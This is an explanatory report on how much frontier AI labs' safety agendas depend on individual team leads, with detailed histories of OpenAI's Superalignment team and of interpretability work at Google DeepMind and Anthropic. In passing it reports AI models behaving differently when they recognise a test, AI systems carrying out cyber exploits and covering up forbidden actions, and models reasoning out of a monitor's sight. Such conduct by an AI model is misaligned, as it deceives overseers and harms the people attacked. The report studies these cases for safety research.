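# How far the safety agendas of frontier AI labs depend on individual team leaders

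## Safety teams, their agendas and their leads

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They also employ researchers who study how the models could do serious harm and how to prevent it. These researchers work in teams, each with a leader, and the teams often publish multi-year plans. Since 2024, several teams, mostly at OpenAI, have closed or changed course at about the time their leader left or took another job. People inside and outside the companies disagree about how much the work depended on those leaders.

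### What the teams do

The term "safety team" covers several different jobs. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described the company's teams when he testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news item on his testimony, reports that a safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). A preparedness team handles the company's rules on catastrophic risk, and an alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values. A model policy team writes the specification of how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations.

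In late 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work roughly by how far off the danger was. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, Safety Systems dealt with models already in use, for instance by protecting users' privacy and reducing false statements; Preparedness dealt with the catastrophic risks of the newest models; and Superalignment worked on hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Google DeepMind has kept more of this work in one team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team as its main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Members study whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do, build tests that tempt a model to commit sabotage, and examine the internal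 workings of models.

Product staff are responsible for whether a model works, sells and ships on time. A safety team produces findings and methods, and occasionally a reason to delay a release. Policy staff work on rules and institutions. Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team at OpenAI belonged mostly to the policy side, since its task was to think about policies for the company and for society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). These roles overlap, however. The Head of Preparedness post that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 involved work with research, policy and product teams, and its results were to feed directly into decisions about model releases (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

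### Safety agendas

A safety agenda is a set of research problems and methods that a team pursues over years to make AI systems safe. Jan Leike's alignment team at OpenAI had a three-part agenda, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023): training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI output, and training them to do alignment research. In July 2023, most of that team moved into Superalignment, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time.

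Labs train models partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for the highly rated ones. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI formed the new team because, as it conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), people would not be able to do so reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. Three lines of research address the problem.

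Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. For example, one AI system might point out flaws in another's output, which makes the human judge's decision easier. Google DeepMind's team calls its version amplified oversight and focuses mostly on debate, in which two models argue against each other and a weaker judge decides.

Weak-to-strong generalization concerns what a model learns from a less capable supervisor. Researchers can't yet test how well people would supervise a superhuman system, so they train a stronger model on labels produced by a weaker one. If the stronger model learns the intended task instead of just copying the weaker model's mistakes, there is some reason to hope that human supervision could still steer a system more capable than humans.

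Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research that makes AI systems safe. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. That researcher would have to be trustworthy, so the plan included deliberately training some models to misbehave, to test whether the team's methods could detect them.

### What a team needs from the company

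A safety agenda first needs researchers. In an early 2025 hiring notice for Google DeepMind's safety team, its head, Rohin Shah, called people by far the biggest bottleneck. He expected that adding any percentage of people below 25 percent would be worth about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of compute. Compute is the processor time needed to train and test AI models, and a lab rations it among its teams. None of Shah's projects was short of it at the time, but that was only one team's situation. An agenda built on running automated researchers at scale needs far more compute, and OpenAI promised Superalignment 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years.

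Safety researchers also need access to unreleased models so they can test them before release. Some research requires a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which companies guard closely. Shah gave this access as a main reason to do safety research inside a lab.

Staff also need permission to publish. Brundage named limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. Shah and Farquhar mention that most of their team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished, and that its recent experiments on debate had not yet appeared. A fall in the number of papers from a team may therefore mean that the research has stopped, or only that the company has stopped releasing it.

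Institutional backing is the staff, compute, written rules, committees and public pledges that a company commits to an agenda. OpenAI has a four-person panel, led by Kolter, that has the authority to halt the release of new AI systems, The Tribune reports. The company also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would put safety and security ahead of financial considerations, Fortune (2025) reported. The California memorandum names only the state's attorney general and Kolter, so even a formal commitment can include a particular person by name. Google has published the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do about them. Shah argued that its publication was good evidence of real backing because it needed agreement from many people across Google, not just quick approval from DeepMind's founders.

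A lab's pledge is poor evidence of the resources its safety team received, because the two can differ a great deal. Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the compute OpenAI had pledged. Tech Brew, relaying a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent.

### What can depend on a lead

A lead is the person who directs a safety team and argues for it inside the company. The arguing may be the harder part. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah said that getting safety work implemented among a frontier company's competing constraints is a bigger challenge than working out what to do. Key-person dependence is the degree to which a team's work would stop or change if one particular person left. A lead can sustain the direction of the research, the existence of the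 team, or a formal duty, and these need to be assessed separately because one may survive the lead's departure when another does not.

Direction means the choice of problems and methods. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of his team's priorities, though he called the number made up. If a team's direction depends on its lead, the remaining researchers will drop the old problems after the lead leaves, even if they have the people and compute to continue. But a change of subject proves little by itself. Google DeepMind's team made two large changes between 2024 and 2026, and Shah led it throughout. After mainly negative results, it moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts. It also began working on the alignment of current Gemini models, which it had previously avoided as a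 poor guide to future risks. If Shah had left in 2025, an outsider could easily have attributed both changes to his departure. Evidence of dependence would have to include some sign that the researchers had no scientific reason of their own to change subject.

Whether the team still exists is easier to observe. If it depended on its lead, the lab would close or merge it soon after the lead left, without trying to find a successor. A team that gets a new head and keeps its staff did not depend on the old head for its existence. But a team's research can continue after the team ends. Kolter testified that other teams at OpenAI now do some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and the company maintained in its safety update (OpenAI, 2024) that safety work had always taken place across the organisation. Checking such a claim requires tracking the projects and the people, because an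 organisation chart is not enough.

A formal duty is something the company has committed to do regardless of who is in charge, such as testing a model before release. The main example at OpenAI is the Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. Signs that such a duty depends on its leader would be that staff skip, shorten or finish tests late after a departure, or that no named person is responsible for a release decision. How vulnerable a duty is to a departure depends partly on how many people share it. In 2024 Shah's team did much of the work under Google's framework itself. By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described that work as spread across a huge number of teams, so losing one lead ought to do less damage now. OpenAI's job advertisement of December 2025, by contrast, assigned the threat models, capability tests,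 risk thresholds and decision on extra safeguards to a single post. Such a duty can outlast its holder as long as the company fills the post. OpenAI's Preparedness work had already had two heads by then. The first, Mądry, presented the work to a US Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023).

### Two explanations for the same events

If a lead resigns and the team closes within weeks, the resignation may have caused the closure. Perhaps nobody else had the standing to ask for compute, the best researchers followed the lead out, and the company saw little point in keeping a team with no one to run it. But the lead may also have resigned because support had already fallen, with the compute not arriving or management losing interest. Training deputies and trying harder to keep leads makes sense in the first case, but in the second, even a well-trained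 deputy would inherit a team that the company has already given up on.

The order of events is the most useful evidence. A compute shortage that began months before a resignation, or a record of refused requests, suggests that support fell first. Fortune's sources on Superalignment point that way, as does Leike's statement on resigning that safety had come second to products, reported by Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Still, people who resign in protest have a reason to blame the company, and the company has a reason to call the change routine. Departures may also be involuntary. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three for a "breach of trust" and that they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Records of what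 a team requested and received would be better evidence than either side's account, but labs do not usually publish them.

Departures for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a better offer elsewhere, are a better test of whether a team depends on its lead. If teams suffer just as badly after those, they probably depended on their leads. Cases where a team closes but its lead stays are also useful, because the lead's resignation cannot have caused the closure. OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and gave its lead, Joshua Achiam, a new title, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness team's last head was also still at the company when its work was divided by subject that summer, although OpenAI denies having disbanded that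 team.

This does not show that support for safety had collapsed, since a company may reorganise because it thinks another arrangement works better. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, the research chief Mark Chen told staff that merging safety with research would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics argued, without quoting figures, that a safety team inside research has less power to block a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) noted. Gizmodo, which was critical of the turnover, acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit served to speed up releases.

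The two explanations can also apply to the same team at different times. For example, a company might cut a team's compute and the lead might resign over it, leaving no one to defend what remained. The company would then have caused the early losses, and the lead's departure some of the later ones, so the dates below matter as much as the names.

| Team at OpenAI | Lead | Lead's dates | What followed | Source |
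|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both left; OpenAI dissolved the team | The Next Web |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Resigned; other departments absorbed the team | Obsolete |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams; Achiam became chief futurist, then resigned in July 2026 | Platformer; Gizmodo |
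| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | In post by December 2023, until July 2024 | Reassigned to AI reasoning; Candela took over | Mądry; Obsolete |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Moved to healthcare applications; several teams shared the work | Obsolete |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Moved to self-improving AI; subject heads report to Saachi Jain; OpenAI denies disbanding the team | The Next Web |
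| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Until late 2024 | Left; Heidecke took over | Obsolete; The Next Web |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left; Jain became interim head under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | The Next Web |

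## How a lead sets a lab's safety agenda

### What a lead supplies

A lead chooses which problem a team works on, at least to begin with. Leike writes on his web page that he developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research and co-wrote the Superalignment team's research plan. This is his own account, but a paper he wrote before joining OpenAI supports much of it. Sutskever also influenced the choice. Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that Sutskever had often asked how models behave on tasks nobody has checked, and that the team had recently begun to study this.

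A lead also recruits. In July 2023 Superalignment had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. He used the interview with Filan to appeal to machine-learning researchers and engineers who had done little work on alignment. It's hard to tell how many people joined because of such appeals and how many came for the compute or the pay. A lab's existing work can also attract a lead. When Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, he posted that he loved the company's work on reward modelling, especially its use of human preferences to align GPT-3, according to a May 2024 VentureBeat article.

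Executives control compute and staff positions, so a lead has to persuade them. Leike argued that his team could turn compute into progress on alignment. Spending more of it on an AI critic, for example, should give the human judge better criticism. He told Filan that OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge large enough to prove it was serious, but that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could still train frontier models. In another interview that summer, Wiblin asked what would happen if the team used all of the pledged compute. Leike was fairly confident that he could make a strong case for a lot more if he had a good plan for using it.

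Such requests are easier for a lead who has standing with the company's top executives. OpenAI announced that Sutskever had made superintelligence alignment his core research focus, so Leike shared the lead with a co-founder, one of the people he would otherwise have had to persuade. A deputy who takes over from a lead may know the research programme but doesn't inherit the lead's standing with executives.

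It is harder to tell how far outsiders' trust depended on the lead. Introducing his interview with Leike, Wiblin called Superalignment the best-resourced attempt anywhere to align superintelligent AI. *AISN 14*, a July 2023 issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, described the team as the largest single commitment by a leading lab or government. Both assessments rested on the company's promise of compute at least as much as on Leike's record. But people soon connected that promise to the team's leaders. The day after Leike and Sutskever left, VentureBeat asked whether OpenAI would still devote the compute to aligning superintelligent AI.

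### From reward modelling to Superalignment

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, gives a system a numerical reward for doing well. But for most useful tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Leike was a researcher at DeepMind in 2018, when he, Krueger and colleagues published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposed learning the reward from people. A person gives feedback on what the system does, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and the system trains to score well with the reward model.

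The paper suggested repeating the procedure for tasks too hard for a person to judge, and called this recursive reward modelling. Researchers first train an agent, A₁, on a simple task with ordinary feedback. At each later step k, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the person evaluate the work of the new agent, Aₖ. For instance, a person training an AI system to write novels would have to read entire novels to rate them. Assistants could summarise the plot and check the spelling, which are both easier than writing a novel.

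The proposal depended on the assumptions that AI systems can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues didn't know whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger ones in the next. If such errors stay within bounds, one could argue that every agent in the series is aligned, much as a proof by induction extends a result from each number to the next. As a warning, they also repeated a result from experiments with Atari games, in which an agent learned to exploit a fixed reward model. Its score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed.

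Leike and his five co-authors described recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, an idea that Paul Christiano and colleagues had published the same year. Leike had also worked with Christiano on an earlier paper about learning from human preferences. So when he moved to OpenAI, which was already training models on human feedback, he brought a version of ideas that several researchers shared.

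The paper described its aim as a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that works. Leike used the phrase again in a blog post of March 2022, *An MVP for alignment*. He later explained to Filan that the minimal product would be the automated researcher, so people would not have to align superintelligence directly. In a passage of the post that appears in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he conceded the danger that a similar system might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment.

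Five months later Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu made this company policy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They named recursive reward modelling as the main direction of their work on helping people evaluate AI. They reported that OpenAI had trained a model to summarise books, which helped people judge the result by also summarising the chapters, much like the novel-writing example of 2018. Another model criticised its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50 percent more flaws. They now applied the old assumption about judging to alignment research itself, which they believed was substantially easier to evaluate than to produce. They admitted that the approach might not be safe, because the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous.

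The Superalignment plan of July 2023 kept this core. The table compares it with the two earlier documents.

| Element | 2018 paper | August 2022 plan | July 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help for human judges | Recursive reward modelling | Recursive reward modelling as the main direction | Scalable oversight, with several techniques to compare |
| AI that does research | An example of a task | One of three pillars | The central goal |
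| Interpretability | One of five ways to build trust in a system | An area where OpenAI admits underinvestment | An automated search for problems inside models |
| Behaviour on unchecked tasks | A challenge for reward models | No separate research line | A research line under Collin Burns |
| Resources and deadline | None | None | A share of the company's compute and a four-year goal |

Most of the table shows Leike's old ideas growing in importance. In 2018 an AI system that ran experiments and wrote research papers was only an example of what recursive reward modelling might achieve, and by 2023 building one was the whole team's goal. Leike told Filan that he gave some version of the plan an 85 percent chance of success, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. One reason was that human feedback had worked so well on language models. But he also said that the team had tried GPT-4, then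 OpenAI's best model, on alignment research and found it not very useful.

Burns and Sutskever started the work on unchecked tasks, which went against Leike's original plan. Leike had wanted to avoid relying on how models behave in unfamiliar situations, because researchers understood this poorly. He planned to check a random sample of everything a system did, so that the unchecked tasks would be of the same kind as the checked ones. Burns and Sutskever asked whether researchers could learn to predict and improve behaviour on tasks of a different kind. In their first experiments, they separated easy problems, which a small model could solve, from harder ones, and looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on both. These experiments began the work on weak-to-strong generalization. Leike's contribution was to accept a good idea despite his earlier plan.

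OpenAI's commercial success also changed the agenda. In 2022, Leike's alignment team had one group working on the company's current models, especially GPT-4, and another working on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT launched, improving human feedback became product work, and Leike estimated that more than a hundred people on other teams, perhaps hundreds, were doing it by July 2023. The second group became Superalignment. Leike kept the part of the agenda closest to his 2018 paper, but his team was no longer responsible for the models people were using.

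### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then moved away from them. Neel Nanda led the team before and after the change. When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild such a list from a few components, called latents, chosen out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept that people recognise.

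Researchers usually measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations and how few latents it needed. These measures improved, but Nanda (2025) said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. He could not tell from better scores whether the technique was useful for anything. The team therefore tested it on a practical task that other methods could also do.

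The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open models. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. To make the task harder, they also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

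The team compared two kinds of detector. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations in a layer. The other used between one and a few dozen latents from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar examples, because a detector based on a few meaningful concepts would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

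The opposite happened. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. Detectors with a single latent did not fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents did, but they were clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Linear probes also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar examples when they used an autoencoder's rebuilt numbers, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

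The autoencoders did help by revealing that all the questions in an early version of the data were among the harmless examples, so a detector could have done well just by spotting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed such patterns before the final comparison. This helped the linear probes too, so the scores probably understate what the autoencoders contributed.

The team did not consider this experiment a sufficient reason to change direction. Harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few latents to capture, or the team's autoencoders may not have been good enough. But other researchers had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on a wide range of datasets and found that autoencoders rarely had an advantage. Nanda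 and Rajamanoharan were among its authors, so it isn't independent support. On the combined evidence, the team gave research on autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later provided more independent support, finding that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features in an artificial test with known answers.

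In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and seven co-authors gave up the ambition of reverse-engineering models completely and set out a new programme. They proposed that researchers start each project from a goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. When exploring without a definite task, researchers should stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and check whether they have found anything they can confirm with an objective test.

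Their leading example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests before release, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about a test with its activity on a contrasting prompt, and subtracted the difference while the model was running. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders had not provided a better method than this very simple one.

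It is hard to say how much of the change was Nanda's doing. He and his co-authors thanked Shah, who heads the wider safety team, for having been right about many of these points well before they were. They also credited researchers outside the company and said team members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to keep. They denied that they were trying to prove their usefulness to Google, and said they had a lot of autonomy. Employees might say this whether or not it was true, but their published results give a good scientific reason for the change. Nanda was still at DeepMind in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), which reported his dispute with Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, over Cammarata's claim that most neurons in a language model are already readable.

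The results showed that autoencoders made poor detectors of harmful intent, but judging interpretability research mainly by tasks of this kind was a separate choice. One reader of the December post objected to that choice, arguing that the most important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have explained in advance what they would be good for. A lead who agreed might have accepted the same results and still kept more people on basic research.

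### Why labs with different leads do similar work

Labs with different leads often arrive at similar agendas, which suggests that shared circumstances matter more than individual leads do. Leike told Filan that it was natural for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to work on similar things, since they were trying to solve the same problem. Companies also had a commercial incentive to pay for research on human feedback, because it made models more valuable. OpenAI would probably have continued its work on human feedback under another head of alignment, because that work had started before Leike arrived.

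Interpretability offers a closer comparison, because Anthropic's team has made much the same change as Google DeepMind's. The team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons concerned the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading that reasoning may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, had also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic would have needed to know why even if the team's lead had preferred basic research.

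Nanda and his co-authors built their opening argument on the work of Jack Lindsey's group, and Lindsey commented on their draft, so some of the similarity between the two teams' conclusions may come from the leads influencing one another. The two leads still disagreed about method. According to Google DeepMind's account, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful before that, and he worries about focusing on them too much. His group had spent a month or two on one project with no definite goal before it found something interesting, whereas Nanda's team would normally have expected a good sign within two weeks.

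Leads seem to influence a lab's emphasis more than its general list of topics. Other labs also worked on human feedback and scalable oversight, so when Filan asked what was distinctive about OpenAI's approach, Leike pointed to its focus on aligning an automated researcher, which he thought no other lab had emphasised in the same way. He added that OpenAI would compare all the main oversight techniques, whereas other labs had favourites, and would look for methods that improved as the company used more compute on them.

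A lead's choice of problems and methods affects how much the team depends on the company. Nanda's team recommends starting with methods such as linear probes, which need little enough compute for researchers outside the large labs to use. Leike's automated researcher needed far more compute, so his choice of problem made his team's success depend on OpenAI's executives repeatedly deciding in its favour over four years.

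## How OpenAI's Superalignment team ended

### The launch and the pledge

OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023. Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement and set themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. In a footnote, they added that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and AI safety researchers.

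OpenAI stated its compute promise twice in the announcement. It first wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligent AI. Leike omitted "secured to date" when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire. Some later accounts also omitted it. Tech Brew describes the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much larger commitment if the company was growing fast.

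### What the 20 percent could mean

The pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. It is unclear from this wording whether that included chips the company had ordered but not yet received. Either way, the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a team that always used 20 percent of the July 2023 amount would have 10 percent of the total after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three.

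The schedule was even less clear. OpenAI never gave the team a definite way to calculate the 20 percent, according to a source quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The source described three schedules that would fit the wording. The table shows how much compute each would have given the team, as a percentage of what the July 2023 compute could do in a year. The fourth-year figure in the last row assumes that the total must reach 20 percent.

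| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get four times as much compute as under either of the other two. Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by the time the team closed also depends on the reading. The team's reported share was 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware according to Tech Brew. That is far below 20 percent a year, and it would meet the 5 percent schedule only if it was a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time and that total had grown at least two and a half times since July 2023. It does fit the third schedule, under which most of the compute was not due until after July 2026. On that schedule OpenAI still had time, but it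 would have had to multiply the team's share roughly tenfold in the final year, and nobody had told the team to expect such a schedule.

OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than specifically to the team. In its announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute. It could therefore have counted compute that other teams used on the problem towards the 20 percent. Kahn does not report anyone at the company making this argument, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

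The announcement also did not say who would decide how much compute the team received, or give outsiders a way to check. OpenAI divided compute among its teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Sutskever and Leike therefore had to secure the compute they had been promised over four years one quarter at a time, from executives who also had to supply other teams.

### The board crisis of November 2023

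In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board said it fired him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted what he had done. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he had signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board.

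That testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Sutskever also confirmed under oath that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He must therefore have begun by November 2022, eight months before he and Leike launched Superalignment. When the team started, its most influential supporter was already considering removing the chief executive, whose goodwill the team would need for four years.

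The witnesses described a dispute about honesty and oversight. Sutskever's 52-page document for the board accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, listed his resistance to oversight among the board's concerns, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Some of these complaints concern safety procedures, but none is about Superalignment's compute. A fight over his team's budget does not seem to have caused the conflict in which Sutskever lost his standing.

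Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle what happened to the Superalignment team, including whether it received the chips OpenAI had promised. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned the company's duties as a charity.

Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024, but he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. According to some press reports, he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. If the sources are right, Superalignment had only one working lead from late November 2023, almost six months before either lead formally left.

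### The refused requests

OpenAI researchers who needed more compute than their quarterly budget allowed could request extra, called "flex" compute internally. Kahn's half-dozen sources told him that executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests, even though its total use never came close to the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was involved in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions. The team still published research, including its December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, but one source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

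Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said its access got worse after the board crisis, and believed Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning and had nothing to do with the failed attempt to remove Altman. Both accounts could be largely right, since the team may have been short of compute from the start and even shorter later, but they support different explanations. A shortage from the beginning would mean that even a co-founder who was chief scientist and sat on the board could not get OpenAI to deliver the compute it had announced. If the shortage mainly began after November, Sutskever's standing had probably been protecting the team.

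The sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or for equity they had already earned. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit documents. The risk the sources took is a reason to take them seriously, but they may have discussed the shortage with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent observations would be.

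There is also no comparison with how other teams' requests were handled. Chips were scarce, and executives may have been rejecting flex requests from all over the company. Refusals would be much stronger evidence of falling support for safety if product teams or other researchers had got what they asked for. Murati's role makes it harder to see the refusals simply as revenge on Sutskever. He testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", so she was unlikely to be hostile to him, yet according to Kahn's sources she took part in turning down his team's requests.

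### May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons on 17 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. The same day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that the company had "effectively dissolved" the team and was integrating its members more deeply into its other research. OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them.

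Sworn testimony from 2026 appears to contradict these dates. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the court that her team and Superalignment had both been closed, and Piedmont Exedra's report places both closures at the end of 2024. The May 2024 articles are more reliable on the date of Superalignment's closure because reporters wrote them the week it happened. The error may be Campbell's or the news site's. Her more general observation, that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there, does not depend on the date.

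Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever, by contrast, wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The agreements that OpenAI required of departing employees make any friendly farewell from that period weak evidence. If Kahn's sources are right, Sutskever also had not seen the team's work for six months and could say little about how the company had been treating it.

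In his reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer for himself and Altman. He said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Neither Axios nor Kahn reports that Altman or Brockman disputed the compute shortage or gave a figure for the compute the team had received.

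They did explain in their answer that they preferred safety work with rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn understood this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on how to make future models safe. Superalignment existed to study those future models. Altman and Brockman may have stopped believing in its approach while still caring about safety. Even then, they would have withdrawn support from its agenda, and a new head with the same research plan would have faced the same problem.

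### The order of events

OpenAI told Axios that it had begun to integrate the team's work into its other research "weeks ago". If so, the company was already breaking up the team before either lead announced he was leaving. Their resignations can't have been the original reason for the breakup, and may even have been a response to it.

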